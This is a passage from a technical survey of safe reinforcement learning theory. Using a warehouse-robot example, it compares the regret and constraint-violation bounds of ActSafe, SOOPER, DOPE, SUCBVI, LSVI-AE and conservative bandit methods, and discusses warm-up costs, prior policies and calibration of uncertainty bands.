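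So commitment doubles the regret but does not change how fast it grows, provided that the agent uses the data to decide when to stop exploring. The bottom row is less favorable to explore-first methods. Any exploration length set in advance will be too short if Δ is small enough, and an agent that tries to cover every possible Δ must explore for longer than a multiple of log N.

### From simple regret to cumulative regret

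ActSafe's bound on simple regret also implies a bound on cumulative regret. Its theorem applies after n\* exploration episodes, and an operator can then run the resulting policy for all remaining episodes. Since reward per episode is bounded, exploration can lose only a finite amount of reward. A simple regret bound gives no comparable cumulative bound for an agent that might explore until the last episode.

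As an illustration, suppose that exploring loses 1 per episode, the most that any episode can lose, and that n\* episodes leave an error of 1/√n\*. Charging this error to all N episodes, which slightly overstates it, gives a total regret of about

n\* + N/√n\*.

A longer exploration phase increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives n\* = (N/2)^(2/3), and the total is then about 1.89·N^(2/3). For N = 1,000, the agent should explore for about 63 episodes, and its total regret will be about 189. The table compares this with a bonus method whose regret is 10√N, where the 10 is arbitrary.

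| N | Best n\* | Explore-first regret | Bonus regret, 10√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 189 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 292 | 877 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,357 | 4,072 | 3,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 18,899 | 10,000 |

Exploring first is better until about N = 22,000. The bonus method eventually does better because √N grows more slowly than N^(2/3), but the two rates differ by a factor of only N^(1/6), so the crossover is very sensitive to constants. The bonus method would be ahead from about N = 340 if its regret were 5√N, but only from about N = 1.4 million if its regret were 20√N. The example also omits logarithmic factors, which could move the crossover just as far.

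The N^(2/3) rate is much worse than the logarithmic rates in the bandit table, more because ActSafe ignores the task reward while it explores than because it later commits. In the bandit, each trial of the inferior option loses Δ in expected reward, so a long exploration phase loses little per trial when the options are nearly equal, which is when the agent needs one. A robot turning in the yard loses a delivery on each trip, even if the routes it will later choose between hardly differ.

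The simple example also leaves out the information gain Γ. In ActSafe's theorem, the error falls roughly as Γ^(3/2)/√n\* if the width β of the error bands grows as √Γ. Minimising the total again, with Γ fixed and every other constant equal to 1, gives 1.89·Γ·N^(2/3). SOOPER's bound is of order Γ^(7/2)√N. On these figures, exploring first has the smaller bound until N reaches about Γ¹⁵/46 episodes, which is 315,000 for Γ = 3 and about 20 trillion for Γ = 10.

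### The price of learning from the prior policy

Setting SOOPER's other constants to 1 makes it look better than it is. SOOPER runs its learned policy until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost the prior policy would still incur, reaches the budget. It then hands over to the prior policy for the rest of the episode. To bound the regret, Wendl and colleagues must show that an agent following the optimal policy would have to hand over less and less often.

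The proof has to address the problem of the robot that never leaves the aisle. An agent hands over prematurely because its model is uncertain about what would follow the optimal action, and by handing over it misses the chance to take that action and find out. The proof therefore assumes that the prior policy draws its action at each step from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_a, truncated to the allowed range, so that it has some chance of choosing an action close to any allowed one. In the warehouse, the robot would occasionally make a fast turn by chance while following its cautious policy.

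The uncertainty that follows the optimal policy's action is then at most M times the uncertainty that follows the prior's. The factor M is called a change-of-measure constant, and its value is

M = p_max (2πσ_a²)^(k/2) e^(L²/(2σ_a²)).

Here k is the number of controls, L is the largest distance between two allowed actions, and p_max is the highest probability density that the optimal policy assigns to any action. The exponential covers the worst case, in which the prior favors actions at one extreme of the allowed range and the optimal policy favors actions at the other.

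For a robot with two controls, each between −1 and 1, k = 2 and L² = 8. The allowed actions fill a square of area 4, so p_max is at least ¼. With σ_a = 0.5, the exponential is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, and the formula gives an M of at least about 3.5 million.

| Randomness of the prior, σ_a | Smallest possible M |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.5 | 3.5 million |
| 1 | 86 |
| 2 | 17 |

No value of σ_a makes M smaller than 17 for this robot. However, a prior with σ_a = 2 chooses its actions almost at random, so it is unlikely to be safe near racks. A steadier prior, with a smaller σ_a, is easier to certify but makes M very large. At σ_a = 0.5, each control multiplies M by almost 1,900, so M is about 6.5 billion with three controls.

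The figure of 3.5 million also holds only if the optimal policy spreads its actions evenly over the whole square. A more precise policy has a higher density. If it spread its actions evenly over a disc of radius 0.1, p_max would be about 32 and M about 440 million. A deterministic policy has no finite density, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

The theorem prescribes a bonus weight that has M as a factor, so M also multiplies the regret bound. If no episode can lose more than 1, a bound of M√N is informative only when N exceeds M². Even with Γ and all other constants set to 1, M = 3.5 million requires about 12 trillion episodes, which would take a robot making one trip a minute 23 million years.

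ActSafe's constants are also far too large for planning. A hypothetical problem might have 20-step episodes, four state variables, four expansions, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, an initial model uncertainty of 1, and noise with standard deviation 0.1. To bring the final policy's reward within 1 of the best reachable, out of a possible 20, the condition in ActSafe's theorem requires about 22 billion exploration episodes, again before counting Γ and β. With the version of the constant in the paper's proof, the figure is 10,000 times larger.

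Longer tasks weaken both guarantees. Doubling the episode length multiplies ActSafe's error bound by 8 if the number of exploration episodes stays the same. SOOPER discounts each successive step by a factor γ, which makes its effective episode length 1/(1 − γ). Its prescribed bonus weight grows with roughly the fifth power of that length, so doubling the length multiplies the weight by about 32.

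### How smooth the dynamics must be

When N is large enough, constants no longer matter, but the powers of Γ still do. The conditions in this part are calculated by combining the published regret bounds with the growth rates of Janz and colleagues, assuming that states and actions stay within a bounded region and that β grows as √Γ.

For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and m input dimensions, Γ grows as N^a with a = m/(2ν + m). SOOPER's bound then grows as N^(1/2 + 7a/2), ignoring logarithms, which is sublinear only if a < 1/7, or ν > 3m. ActSafe's error scales as n\*^(−(1 − 3a)/2), so it shrinks only if ν > m, the condition already found for its theorem. For the robot with four state variables and two controls, m = 6, so SOOPER's theorem requires ν > 18 and ActSafe's requires ν > 6.

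Between those values, only the explore-first theorem gives a useful guarantee of either kind. As before, its error bound can be converted into a bound on total regret, which grows as N^(2/3 + m/(3ν)) with the best choice of n\*. The table gives the exponent of N for different degrees of smoothness. An exponent of 1 or more makes the bound useless, since regret can never grow faster than N. The last column shows the corresponding bound of Sukhija and colleagues, Γ^(3/2)√N, for a bonus method without a safety constraint.

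| ν/m | ActSafe, converted | SOOPER | Bonus method, no safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

SOOPER's bound grows more slowly than the converted ActSafe bound only when ν is more than about 7.9 times m. For the six-dimensional robot, ν would have to exceed 47. A ν that large corresponds to extremely smooth dynamics, unlike those of a wheel that suddenly loses its grip.

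The last column suggests that SOOPER's weakness comes from its safety analysis, which raises the power of Γ from 3/2 to 7/2, rather than from the bonus itself. Without a safety constraint, the bonus method's bound is sublinear when ν > m, the same condition as for ActSafe, and under that condition it grows more slowly than the converted explore-first bound. One of the two extra powers of Γ comes from the bonus weight, which grows as √Γ in Sukhija and colleagues' theorem but as Γ^(3/2) in SOOPER. SOOPER's pessimistic forecast adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, and this penalty is proportional to β. SOOPER's bonus weight grows faster because it contains roughly the cube of that penalty.

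For the squared-exponential kernel, Γ grows only as a power of log N, so both bounds are eventually sublinear and SOOPER's has the better rate. However, the bounds can take many episodes to become small. With two input dimensions and all constants equal to 1, ActSafe's error bound falls below 1 after about a billion episodes, and SOOPER's bound on average regret does so after about 10³⁰ episodes.

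The cumulative guarantee therefore covers more, but its bound is numerically better only for very smooth dynamics and very long runs. It is weaker on simple regret. Dividing SOOPER's bound by N gives Γ^(7/2)/√N for the policy of a randomly chosen episode, compared with Γ^(3/2)/√N for ActSafe's final policy after N exploration episodes. The explore-first theorem thus gives a tighter bound for an operator who cares only about the final policy.

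### Different yardsticks

The two theorems measure regret against different ideal policies, although these comparisons treat the policy as the same. The theorems also start from different assumptions.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem limits | Shortfall of the policy chosen after n\* episodes | Sum of the shortfalls in all N episodes |
| Growth of the bound | Γ^(3/2)/√n\* | Γ^(7/2)√N |
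| Policy used for comparison | Best in the set reachable by H expansions | Best that stays strictly below the budget and has a bounded action density |
| Starting knowledge | At least one safe policy | A randomised prior, safe under every initially plausible model and never costlier than the optimal policy from any state |
| Spare budget required | ε at each expansion | A positive margin, δ_c, at every moment |
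| Length of an episode | T steps | Unlimited, with later steps discounted |
| Safety while learning | Average cost within d in every episode, with probability 1 − δ | The same |
| Smoothness needed for a Matérn kernel | ν > m | ν > 3m |

ActSafe's standard is easier to meet than SOOPER's because the reachable set may exclude the best safe policy. The standard also depends on how long the agent explores. A policy is in the reachable set only if it leaves a margin of ε in the budget, and a short exploration phase can achieve only a large ε, so it is judged against a smaller set. In the earlier example, the best reachable policy earns 7 and the best safe policy earns 10. An agent that matches the best reachable policy has no regret by ActSafe's standard but loses 3 per episode by SOOPER's. Over 1,000 episodes, this adds 3,000 of regret that the N^(2/3) calculation does not include.

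SOOPER can reach some policies that ActSafe's theorem does not cover. It does not need a chain of policies that are each nearly identical to the last. It can run a policy very different from the prior policy, as long as it could switch to the prior at any moment and still stay within the budget. For example, a robot might be able to take a fast route through an open yard right away, because it can brake and continue slowly from any point on the route.

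This ability depends on an unusually good prior. ActSafe's initial policy needs to be safe only from the usual starting position, while SOOPER's prior must also handle states it would never visit by itself, such as the middle of a fast turn. If it cannot, SOOPER's comparator shrinks too, and most of the difference between the two comparators in the table disappears.

Wendl and colleagues assume that the optimal policy's average cost is below the budget d. They also take the margin δ_c to be positive, which is a further condition. This margin is the smallest amount of budget that would remain if the optimal policy took one more action and the prior then took over. Their proof takes the minimum over everything that might already have happened in the episode and counts costs already incurred in full, so an average cost below d does not guarantee that δ_c is positive.

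The route through the gap, for example, causes 0.04 collisions per trip, which is within the budget of 0.1. But on the rare trip with a collision, the cost immediately reaches nearly 1 and δ_c is negative. SOOPER then makes the robot drive cautiously for the rest of that trip, however accurate its model of the floor is. If this loses a reward of 3 on 4% of trips, the average loss is 0.12 per trip. This loss never shrinks, so regret relative to the best allowed policy grows linearly. SOOPER's regret theorem therefore suits costs that build up in small amounts, such as wear or time spent close to a rack, better than rare accidents with a large cost.

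When δ_c is positive but small, the bound is large because the prescribed bonus weight is inversely proportional to δ_c. In many constrained problems, the best policy uses the whole budget because taking slightly more risk earns slightly more reward. The comparison policy must then give up some reward to keep a margin. Halving the margin moves the comparison policy closer to the true optimum but doubles the prescribed bonus weight.

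### Loose bounds and real robots

The regret bounds may not predict how the algorithms behave. An upper bound is the most regret that a particular proof allows, and actual regret may be far lower. An algorithm with a larger bound may simply have a looser proof.

The reply is right that the constants are loose. The calculation of M ignores that truncating a Gaussian raises its density inside the allowed range. When the prior is centered on a corner of the square, correcting this divides the worst-case ratio by about four. The proof also lets the prior and the optimal policy differ as much as possible in every state, but a sensible cautious driver and a sensible fast one will agree most of the time. ActSafe's proof is similarly loose because it allows a small error in the dynamics to cause the maximum loss on every remaining step.

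The smoothness conditions may also be stricter than necessary, since the elaborate single-choice algorithm that achieves √(Γn) needs none. No lower bound shows that safe exploration needs ν > 3m, or even ν > m. Such a bound would have to hold for every algorithm, as the bandit theorems do, but neither ActSafe's theorem nor SOOPER's does.

But the reply also weakens the case for SOOPER. Wendl and colleagues object that a bound on simple regret doesn't rule out large losses during exploration, but this gap in the theorem is no better a guide to how a real robot will perform than the size of M is. ActSafe's losses while exploring are in any case at most n\* times the largest possible loss in one episode. Anyone who dismisses SOOPER's 12 trillion episodes as an artefact of the proof cannot also treat its √N bound as evidence that the robot will lose less reward in its first thousand trips.

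The formulas are more useful for showing what M and n\* depend on. M grows as the prior becomes less random, which suggests that SOOPER will learn slowly when this cautious policy hardly varies its actions. ActSafe's n\* grows with the number of times the safe set must expand to get from the initial policies to a good one. Engineers can test both predictions in a simulator by varying the prior's randomness or the initial safe set, without needing an N large enough for the theorems to apply.

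## Early costs that the regret bounds leave out

ActSafe's theorem does not limit the reward lost during exploration, and SOOPER's limits only the total over all episodes. An operator may care just as much about when the loss occurs. If a robot delivers no parcels in its first month, the warehouse may stop using it, even if its ten-year average would have been excellent. Regret also omits safety violations and the data and simulator time that an agent uses before its first official episode.

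### Poor first episodes

Suppose a theorem limits total regret over N episodes to 10√N for every N, and no episode can lose more than 1. After 100 episodes the limit is 100, so the agent may have lost the maximum in every episode. If the theorem applies only to a run length chosen in advance, say 10,000 episodes, the limit is 1,000, and the agent may lose the maximum in each of the first 1,000 episodes.

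The bonus itself can cause such a start. In the earlier example, the uncertainties along a trip summed to 0.3 in the aisle and 1.3 in the yard. Suppose a trip down the aisle earns 7 and a trip to the yard earns nothing. With a bonus weight of 5, the aisle scores 8.5 and the yard 6.5, so the robot delivers parcels. With a weight of 20, the aisle scores 13 and the yard 26, so the robot drives to the yard until the summed uncertainty there falls to 0.65. During those trips, it behaves just like a robot running ActSafe's exploration phase.

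SOOPER's theorem requires a far larger weight. That weight contains the factor M, which was at least 3.5 million for a robot with two controls and a moderately random prior. At a weight of 3.5 million, a reward difference of 7 affects the choice only when the two sums differ by less than about 0.000002. So an agent with the weight that guarantees low cumulative regret would begin much like an explore-first agent. Engineers choose smaller weights by experiment. Wendl and colleagues report that a large weight makes the agent explore too much and lowers its reward over a short run.

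For an operator who already has a cautious policy, the natural measure of early loss is how long the agent takes to overtake that policy in total reward. If a robot explores for 300 trips without reward while the cautious policy would have earned 7 on each, it is 2,100 behind. If it then earns 10 per trip, it gains 3 each time and catches up after 1,000 trips in total. Regret does not show this figure because it compares the agent with the best policy, not the one the operator would otherwise use.

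### A floor under the reward

The direct remedy is to constrain the reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while always keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline. The company has a default option with average reward μ₀. After every round n, its total reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀n, where α is the share of the default's reward that it is willing to give up.

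In each round, the algorithm picks an option optimistically. Before trying it, the algorithm adds the lowest plausible reward of the new trial to a cautious estimate of its total reward so far. If the sum stays above the floor, it tries the option. Otherwise, it plays the default and keeps the surplus, αμ₀, to use toward a later trial.

Suppose the cautious route down the aisle earns 7 per trip and α = 0.1, so the floor is 6.3 per trip. Each aisle trip adds 0.7 to the robot's surplus over the floor, and a trip to the yard that earns nothing reduces the surplus by 6.3, so the robot can visit the yard once in ten trips. If it later finds a route that reliably earns 10, each trip adds 3.7, and two trips build enough surplus for a visit. The floor therefore restricts exploration most at the start, when the agent knows least.

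Wu and colleagues show that the floor adds regret of order k/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors, to the usual √(kN) for k options with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent has to earn less than the default would while it learns which options are good, and it can offset that loss only with reward it has already accumulated above the floor. The table uses k = 10 and μ₀ = 0.5 and sets the other constants to 1.

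| Share the agent may give up, α | Default rounds needed for each round that earns nothing | Added regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2,000 |

The added regret hardly grows with N, so it matters little in a long enough run. Over 10,000 rounds, however, √(kN) is only 316, and a floor at 99% of the default adds several times more regret than learning does. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can avoid this added regret on every problem.

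*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to agents that move between states. The default is now a whole policy, and the agent must use its partial knowledge of the dynamics to estimate the lowest plausible reward of policies it has never run. The paper gives one algorithm for episodes and one for continuous operation. Both stay at or above the floor with high probability and still have sublinear regret. *Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much reward an agent must accumulate by following the baseline before it can explore, and derives lower bounds for both bandits and reinforcement learning.

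A floor can greatly increase regret. Suppose the robot must make 300 trips to the yard that earn nothing before it can use a route that earns 10 per trip. Without a floor, it makes the yard trips first and loses 3,000 against the best policy. With α = 0.1, it has to spread them over 3,000 trips. The 300 yard trips still lose 3,000, and the 2,700 aisle trips lose 3 each, or 8,100 more. The floor protects the operator's monthly figures but raises the regret from 3,000 to 11,100.

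SOOPER also has a default, its prior policy, which takes over when the predicted cost reaches the budget. Because the handover depends on cost, it does not put a floor under reward. If a robot were turning circles in the empty yard, it would collect no reward, but SOOPER would let it continue to the end of the trip because it endangers nothing. If the bonus were large enough, the planner would send it back on the next trip too. A robot on its highest-reward trip so far would still have to hand over control once the predicted cost reached the budget.

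The prior's reward does enter SOOPER's planning. When the agent trains inside its model, Wendl and colleagues end each simulated trip at the handover to the prior and credit the agent with the lowest reward that the prior could plausibly earn from there. This encourages the agent to look for trips that beat the prior. But the planner also adds the uncertainty bonus, so it can favor a trip for its uncertainty alone. A real floor on reward would require a running total of reward and a pessimistic forecast of the learned policy's reward. It would also require a new regret proof, since the robot would sometimes fall back on the prior because reward was too low.

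### Violations without prior knowledge

A robot that knows nothing about danger cannot be sure of avoiding it. Suppose there are two gaps between the racks, one of them too narrow, and the robot must drive through one. Before its first move it has the same information whichever gap is too narrow, so it chooses the left gap with the same probability p in both cases. It crashes with probability p if the left gap is too narrow and 1 − p if the right one is, and at least one of these probabilities is ½ or more. The robot could avoid this risk by standing still only if it already knew that standing still was safe, which is prior knowledge.

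Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound on expected total violation. Let S be the number of states, T the number of steps in an episode and N the number of episodes, with a reward of at most 1 per step. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most TN/24 on every problem, then its expected total violation is at least of order √(STN) on some problem. The condition on regret is weak, since the largest possible regret is TN. They also prove that safety can slow learning, by constructing problems on which an unconstrained agent can keep its regret well below √N, while any agent whose violations grow slowly enough must have regret of order √N on at least one of them.

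If violations are unavoidable, the next best aim is to make their total grow more slowly than the number of episodes. SUCBVI, the main algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, achieves this for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Each state has a hidden safety cost, and the agent gets a noisy reading of it on each visit. After n visits, the agent averages its readings, subtracts a margin proportional to 1/√n, and treats the state as unsafe only if the result still exceeds the threshold. ActSafe instead adds its margin to the cost.

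Some states are harmless in themselves but leave no safe way out, such as when the robot reaches the mouth of the gap too fast to stop. SUCBVI finds these states by working backwards from the last step of the episode. It lists a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has led at least once to a state already on the list. In unlisted states, the agent chooses the most promising action among those that have never led to a listed state. If it ends up in a listed state anyway, it chooses actions for reward alone.

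The violation bound has two parts. After n visits to a state that the agent still takes to be safe, the true cost can exceed the threshold by at most about 1/√n, which adds up to √(STN) over all states and visits. The rest comes from surprises, when an action leads somewhere it has never led before. With A actions there can be at most S²AT surprises, and each can spoil at most T steps, so the bound is

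√(STN) + S²AT².

If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the agent identifies each one after a limited number of visits. S/g can then replace the first term, and the total violation no longer grows with N.

For realistic problem sizes, the surprise term, S²AT², matters more than the rate. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, it is 16 million. Since a step can violate the threshold by at most 1, the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken more than 16 million steps (800,000 episodes). Actual violations may be far fewer, because most actions can lead to only a few next states.

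Wei, Liu and Ying, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2024), address problems with too many states to list. They assume that the dynamics and the reward are linear in q known features, and that every state offers at least one safe action, although the agent does not know which. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, chooses the action a in state s that maximises

Q(s, a) − Z·max{g(s, a), 0}.

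Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward, and g is an optimistic estimate of how far the action exceeds the safety limit. The penalty Z increases with each violation and grows at least as fast as the number of episodes.

Suppose the robot estimates that a risky turn would earn 3 more reward than a safe one but exceed the limit by 0.05. The penalty outweighs the extra reward once Z is above 60. If the estimates stay the same, the robot will take the turn freely in its first few dozen episodes and stop by about the sixtieth. Wei and colleagues intend this. They argue that an agent without a known safe action has to try apparently unsafe ones promptly, and that exploring aggressively at the start makes most later episodes safer.

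The total violation of LSVI-AE grows as T√(qN) if the safety cost is also linear in the features. If the safety cost belongs to a kernel's class of functions, the bound is TΓ√N, which for a Matérn kernel is again sublinear only if 2ν > m. Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(TN), so the growth with N cannot be improved in the linear case. The bound on the average violation per episode still falls slowly. With 20 steps, 10 features and all constants equal to 1, it is 0.63 after 10,000 episodes and 0.1 after 400,000.

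A sublinear bound on violations has the same gap as one on regret, because it allows the worst violations to come first. Later gains can at least offset reward lost early, but good performance later does not undo an injury the robot has already caused.

### Buying zero violations with a baseline

An agent that knows a safe policy can avoid all violations with high probability, but it may earn less reward early on. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) study this tradeoff in *DOPE* for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their agent knows a baseline policy and its average cost, which must be strictly below the budget. The planner adds an uncertainty penalty to the safety cost. To encourage exploration, it subtracts an uncertainty term from the loss it minimises and assumes the most favourable plausible dynamics.

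In the first episodes the safety penalty is so large that no policy may pass the check, including the baseline itself. The agent therefore simply runs the baseline for a number of episodes of order

N₀ = S²AT⁴/h²,

where h is the part of the budget that the baseline leaves unused. During this time its regret grows linearly. The regret over the whole run is nevertheless of order ST³√(AN)/h, which is sublinear.

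No episode can lose more than T, so total regret over N episodes is at most TN, and the regret bound adds no information until ST³√(AN)/h falls below that. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this happens at N = N₀. The theorem therefore allows an entire initial phase in which the agent does not improve at all.

That phase can be long. Bura and colleagues test their method on problems that include a media-streaming device with 21 buffer levels, 2 actions and 10 steps. The budget is 5 and the baseline uses 1 of it, so h = 4. With constants and logarithms set to 1, N₀ is about 550,000 episodes. It would be about 1.4 million for a baseline that used half the budget, so under this formula a more cautious baseline shortens the phase. In their experiments, though, less cautious baselines gave somewhat lower regret, presumably because they added less regret per episode.

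Algorithms whose regret bounds grow at the same rate in N can differ greatly in this phase. Like DOPE, the earlier method OptPess-LP has regret of order √N and no violations. But when Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, its regret grew linearly for a very long time because it was so pessimistic about safety that it kept choosing the baseline. DOPE changed to square-root growth much sooner.

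| | SUCBVI | LSVI-AE | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge at the start | None | None | A safe policy and its average cost |
| Setting | S states and A actions | Linear in q features | S states and A actions |
| What counts as a violation | Any excess at a single step | Any excess at a single step | A policy whose average cost exceeds the budget |
| Total violation | √(STN) + S²AT² | T√(qN), for linear costs | None, with high probability |
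| Total regret | T√(SATN) | T²√(q³N) | ST³√(AN)/h |

The table omits constants and logarithms. (For SUCBVI it gives the regret in the theorem. The paper's abstract has an extra factor of √T.)

### Before the first counted episode

ActSafe and SOOPER also come with guarantees of no violations, and they too rely on something the agent has before it starts. In ActSafe's experiments with camera images, the agent first collects data during a warm-up of 200,000 steps, in which nothing directly penalises unsafe behaviour. According to As and colleagues, a neural network with random initial weights cannot keep an agent safe without further prior knowledge, and the warm-up imitates a controlled or supervised setting. The warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data.

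A small share of the data can still contain a large share of the harm. With 1,000 steps per episode, the warm-up lasts 200 of the 5,000 episodes. Suppose the agent's cost averages 60 per episode during the warm-up and 20 afterwards, against a budget of 25. The average over the whole run is 21.6, which is within budget even though the warm-up episodes averaged more than twice the budget. On a real robot, someone would have to supervise those episodes, pad the racks or accept the damage. At 60 steps per second, the control rate of Wendl and colleagues' race car, the warm-up's 200,000 steps take just under an hour, which is easy to arrange for a toy car but harder for a vehicle that can hurt someone.

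A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another experiment, As and colleagues trained an agent for 300,000 steps in one environment, then moved it to another with different motor gearing and floor damping. The transfer was consistently safe only when the agent was pessimistic about the model and used an optimiser designed to keep every intermediate policy within the constraint.

SOOPER has no unpenalised warm-up, but it needs a prior policy that has to be obtained beforehand. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on 2 million recorded transitions from a simulated navigation task. This is ten times ActSafe's warm-up, or more than nine hours of driving at the race car's rate. If the records come from vehicles that were working anyway, collecting them adds almost no time or collisions. If someone sent a robot out to collect them, the time and any collisions should be counted.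 Since the practical version of SOOPER also learns the cost function, it would learn little about collisions from records that contain none.

The prior may contain much of what the agent needs to know about the task, as well as about safety. Wendl and colleagues tested a robot on reaching a smaller goal than the one its prior had trained on. They included two variants that learned their own policies from scratch, one of which could still fall back on the prior for safety. Neither converged within 200 episodes. A comparison that counts only online episodes leaves out the earlier learning that SOOPER relies on.

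Making a safe prior is itself a research problem. Wendl and colleagues describe one method, which starts from a simulator with predicted dynamics μ₀ and a known limit u on how far the real dynamics can differ. A prior that stays within budget for every system inside μ₀ ± u is safe on the real one. But someone must supply u. If u is too small, the prior may be unsafe, and if it is too large, no useful policy will stay within budget for every system in the range.

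*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap by modifying domain randomisation, a common method that trains a policy in many simulators with different physical parameters. The usual version averages over the simulators, which can hide a dangerous case. If a policy causes no collisions on four simulated floors and 0.4 per trip on a fifth, the average is 0.08, within a budget of 0.1, but a real floor like the fifth would produce four times the budgeted collisions. SPiDR adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the difference matters. As, Qu and colleagues proved a safety guarantee and tested the method on two kinds of real robot. The method still needs simulators whose range of behaviour covers the real system.

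Checking a prior on the real machine uses up trips too. If each trip can have at most one collision, an engineer needs 29 test trips in a row without a collision to be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below 0.1 per trip, and 299 to be 95% confident that it is below 0.01. These trips come before the first learning episode, and if the prior is unsafe, the operator will find out during them.

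### Error bands that are too narrow

The safety theorems of both algorithms hold only for calibrated error bands, which no theorem guarantees for the neural-network ensembles in the large experiments.

Several networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose five networks were trained only on dry concrete and the robot comes to a polished patch. They all predict a stopping distance close to 0.8 metres, with σ = 0.01, so for β = 2 the band runs from 0.78 to 0.82. The true distance is 1.0 metres. If the robot relies on the band and starts to brake 0.85 metres from a rack, it will hit the rack.

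In ActSafe, such an error lowers the estimated worst-case cost of a dangerous policy, so the policy enters the certified set. In SOOPER, it lowers the predicted cost of following the prior from the robot's current position, so the handover to the prior comes too late. Even a prior that is safe from the start of a trip may be unable to stop a robot that is already sliding.

The error also makes itself harder to discover, because both algorithms explore where σ is large and so make no exploratory trips to a region where σ is falsely small. The robot goes there when the reward is attractive, and by then the safety check has approved the visit. A planner that searches many policies for one that just meets the budget will also tend to find those whose costs the model underestimates.

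The practical versions also depart from the theory in how they use σ. As and colleagues define the plausible set in their camera experiments as the members of the ensemble, and the true dynamics will hardly ever coincide with one of a few networks. To be pessimistic, they add λ_p times σ to the safety cost at each step and tune λ_p by hand. SOOPER uses the same kind of penalty, but its theorem prescribes the value

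λ_p = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m_s)β/√ρ,

where ρ and γ are again the noise variance and the discount factor, m_s is the number of state variables, and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost in a step and a bound on the kernel.

With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and C̄ = 1, λ_p is 5,940. Even if the model predicts no collisions, the discounted sum of σ along the prior's path must be below about 0.000017 to keep the forecast under a budget of 0.1. Otherwise the agent switches to the prior at once. A smaller λ_p lets the agent learn sooner, but the proof no longer covers it. Engineers therefore either keep the guarantee and risk a long period without learning, or lower λ_p and have to establish the robot's safety by testing.

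The bands are hard to test. Both papers point to methods that adjust a model's bands after training to contain the right fraction of observed outcomes. But even if 95% of outcomes fall inside, a trip of 1,000 steps will have about 50 outside, and the theorems allow none. The test data also come from policies the robot has already run, while the next policy may take it somewhere new. Wendl and colleagues found that their ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. This is good evidence for the tasks they tried, but the bands would need to be tested again for another floor or robot.

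### What a fair account would report

Two methods can have the same regret curve and very different bills. To compare them, an operator would need at least the following figures:

- the reward in each early episode, next to what the prior or baseline policy would have earned in its place;
- the largest accumulated shortfall against that policy, and the number of episodes until the agent makes it up;
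- the safety cost in every episode, with the number and size of the excesses, since an average over the run can hide them;
- the length of any warm-up, the cost incurred during it, and the measures that kept it from doing damage;
- the amount and origin of the data behind the prior policy, including violations during its collection, and the other tasks that share the expense;
- the simulator's assumed range of error, and the number of real trips that engineers used to check the prior;
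- the trial runs that went into choosing the pessimism and bonus weights, with their violations;
- the fraction of outcomes outside the error bands, measured on the first run of each new policy before the model learns from it.

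## Choosing the exploration length and the bonus weight

An explore-first method needs an exploration length, n\*, and a bonus method needs a bonus weight, λ. The values in the theorems are far too large to use, so engineers have to choose both themselves. As long as the error bands are calibrated, a bad choice lowers reward but does not affect safety. SOOPER checks predicted cost the same way whatever λ is, and Wachi and Sui note that their rules for ending exploration early do not affect the rover's safety.

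### Three policies and a thousand trips

Suppose the warehouse robot will make N = 1,000 trips and has three policies. Policy A keeps to the aisle and earns 0.5 per trip. Policy B practises fast turns in the yard, occasionally delivers a parcel and earns 0.2. Policy C takes the gap and earns 1. All three are safe, but the robot can certify C only after running B ten times. Since C is the best allowed policy, each run of A adds 0.5 to the regret and each run of B adds 0.8.

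An explore-first robot runs B for n\* trips, then switches to the best certified policy. With n\* = 9, it loses 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 while exploring and stops one trip short of certifying C. It then runs A for the remaining 991 trips and loses another 495.5, for a total of about 503. With n\* = 10, it certifies C and loses only 8, while n\* = 100 raises the loss to 80.

A bonus robot adds λ/√(k + 1) to B's score, where k is the number of times it has run B, and runs the certified policy with the highest score. A real bonus would also apply to A and C. B scores higher than A as long as 0.2 + λ/√(k + 1) > 0.5, which means k + 1 < (λ/0.3)².

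With λ = 0.9 this limit is 9, so the robot runs B eight times and then settles on A, for a regret of about 502. With λ = 1 the limit is 11.1, which allows the tenth run of B that certifies C. C then scores 1 against about 0.5 for B, so the robot switches to C, for a regret of 8. With λ = 10 the robot also certifies C after ten runs, but B keeps the higher score until k + 1 passes (10/0.8)², or about 156. The robot therefore runs B 156 times, for a regret of 125.

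| Setting | Runs of B | Regret, N = 1,000 | Regret, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n\* = 9 | 9 | 503 | 5,003 |
| n\* = 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| n\* = 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| λ = 0.9 | 8 | 502 | 5,002 |
| λ = 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| λ = 10 | 156 | 125 | 125 |

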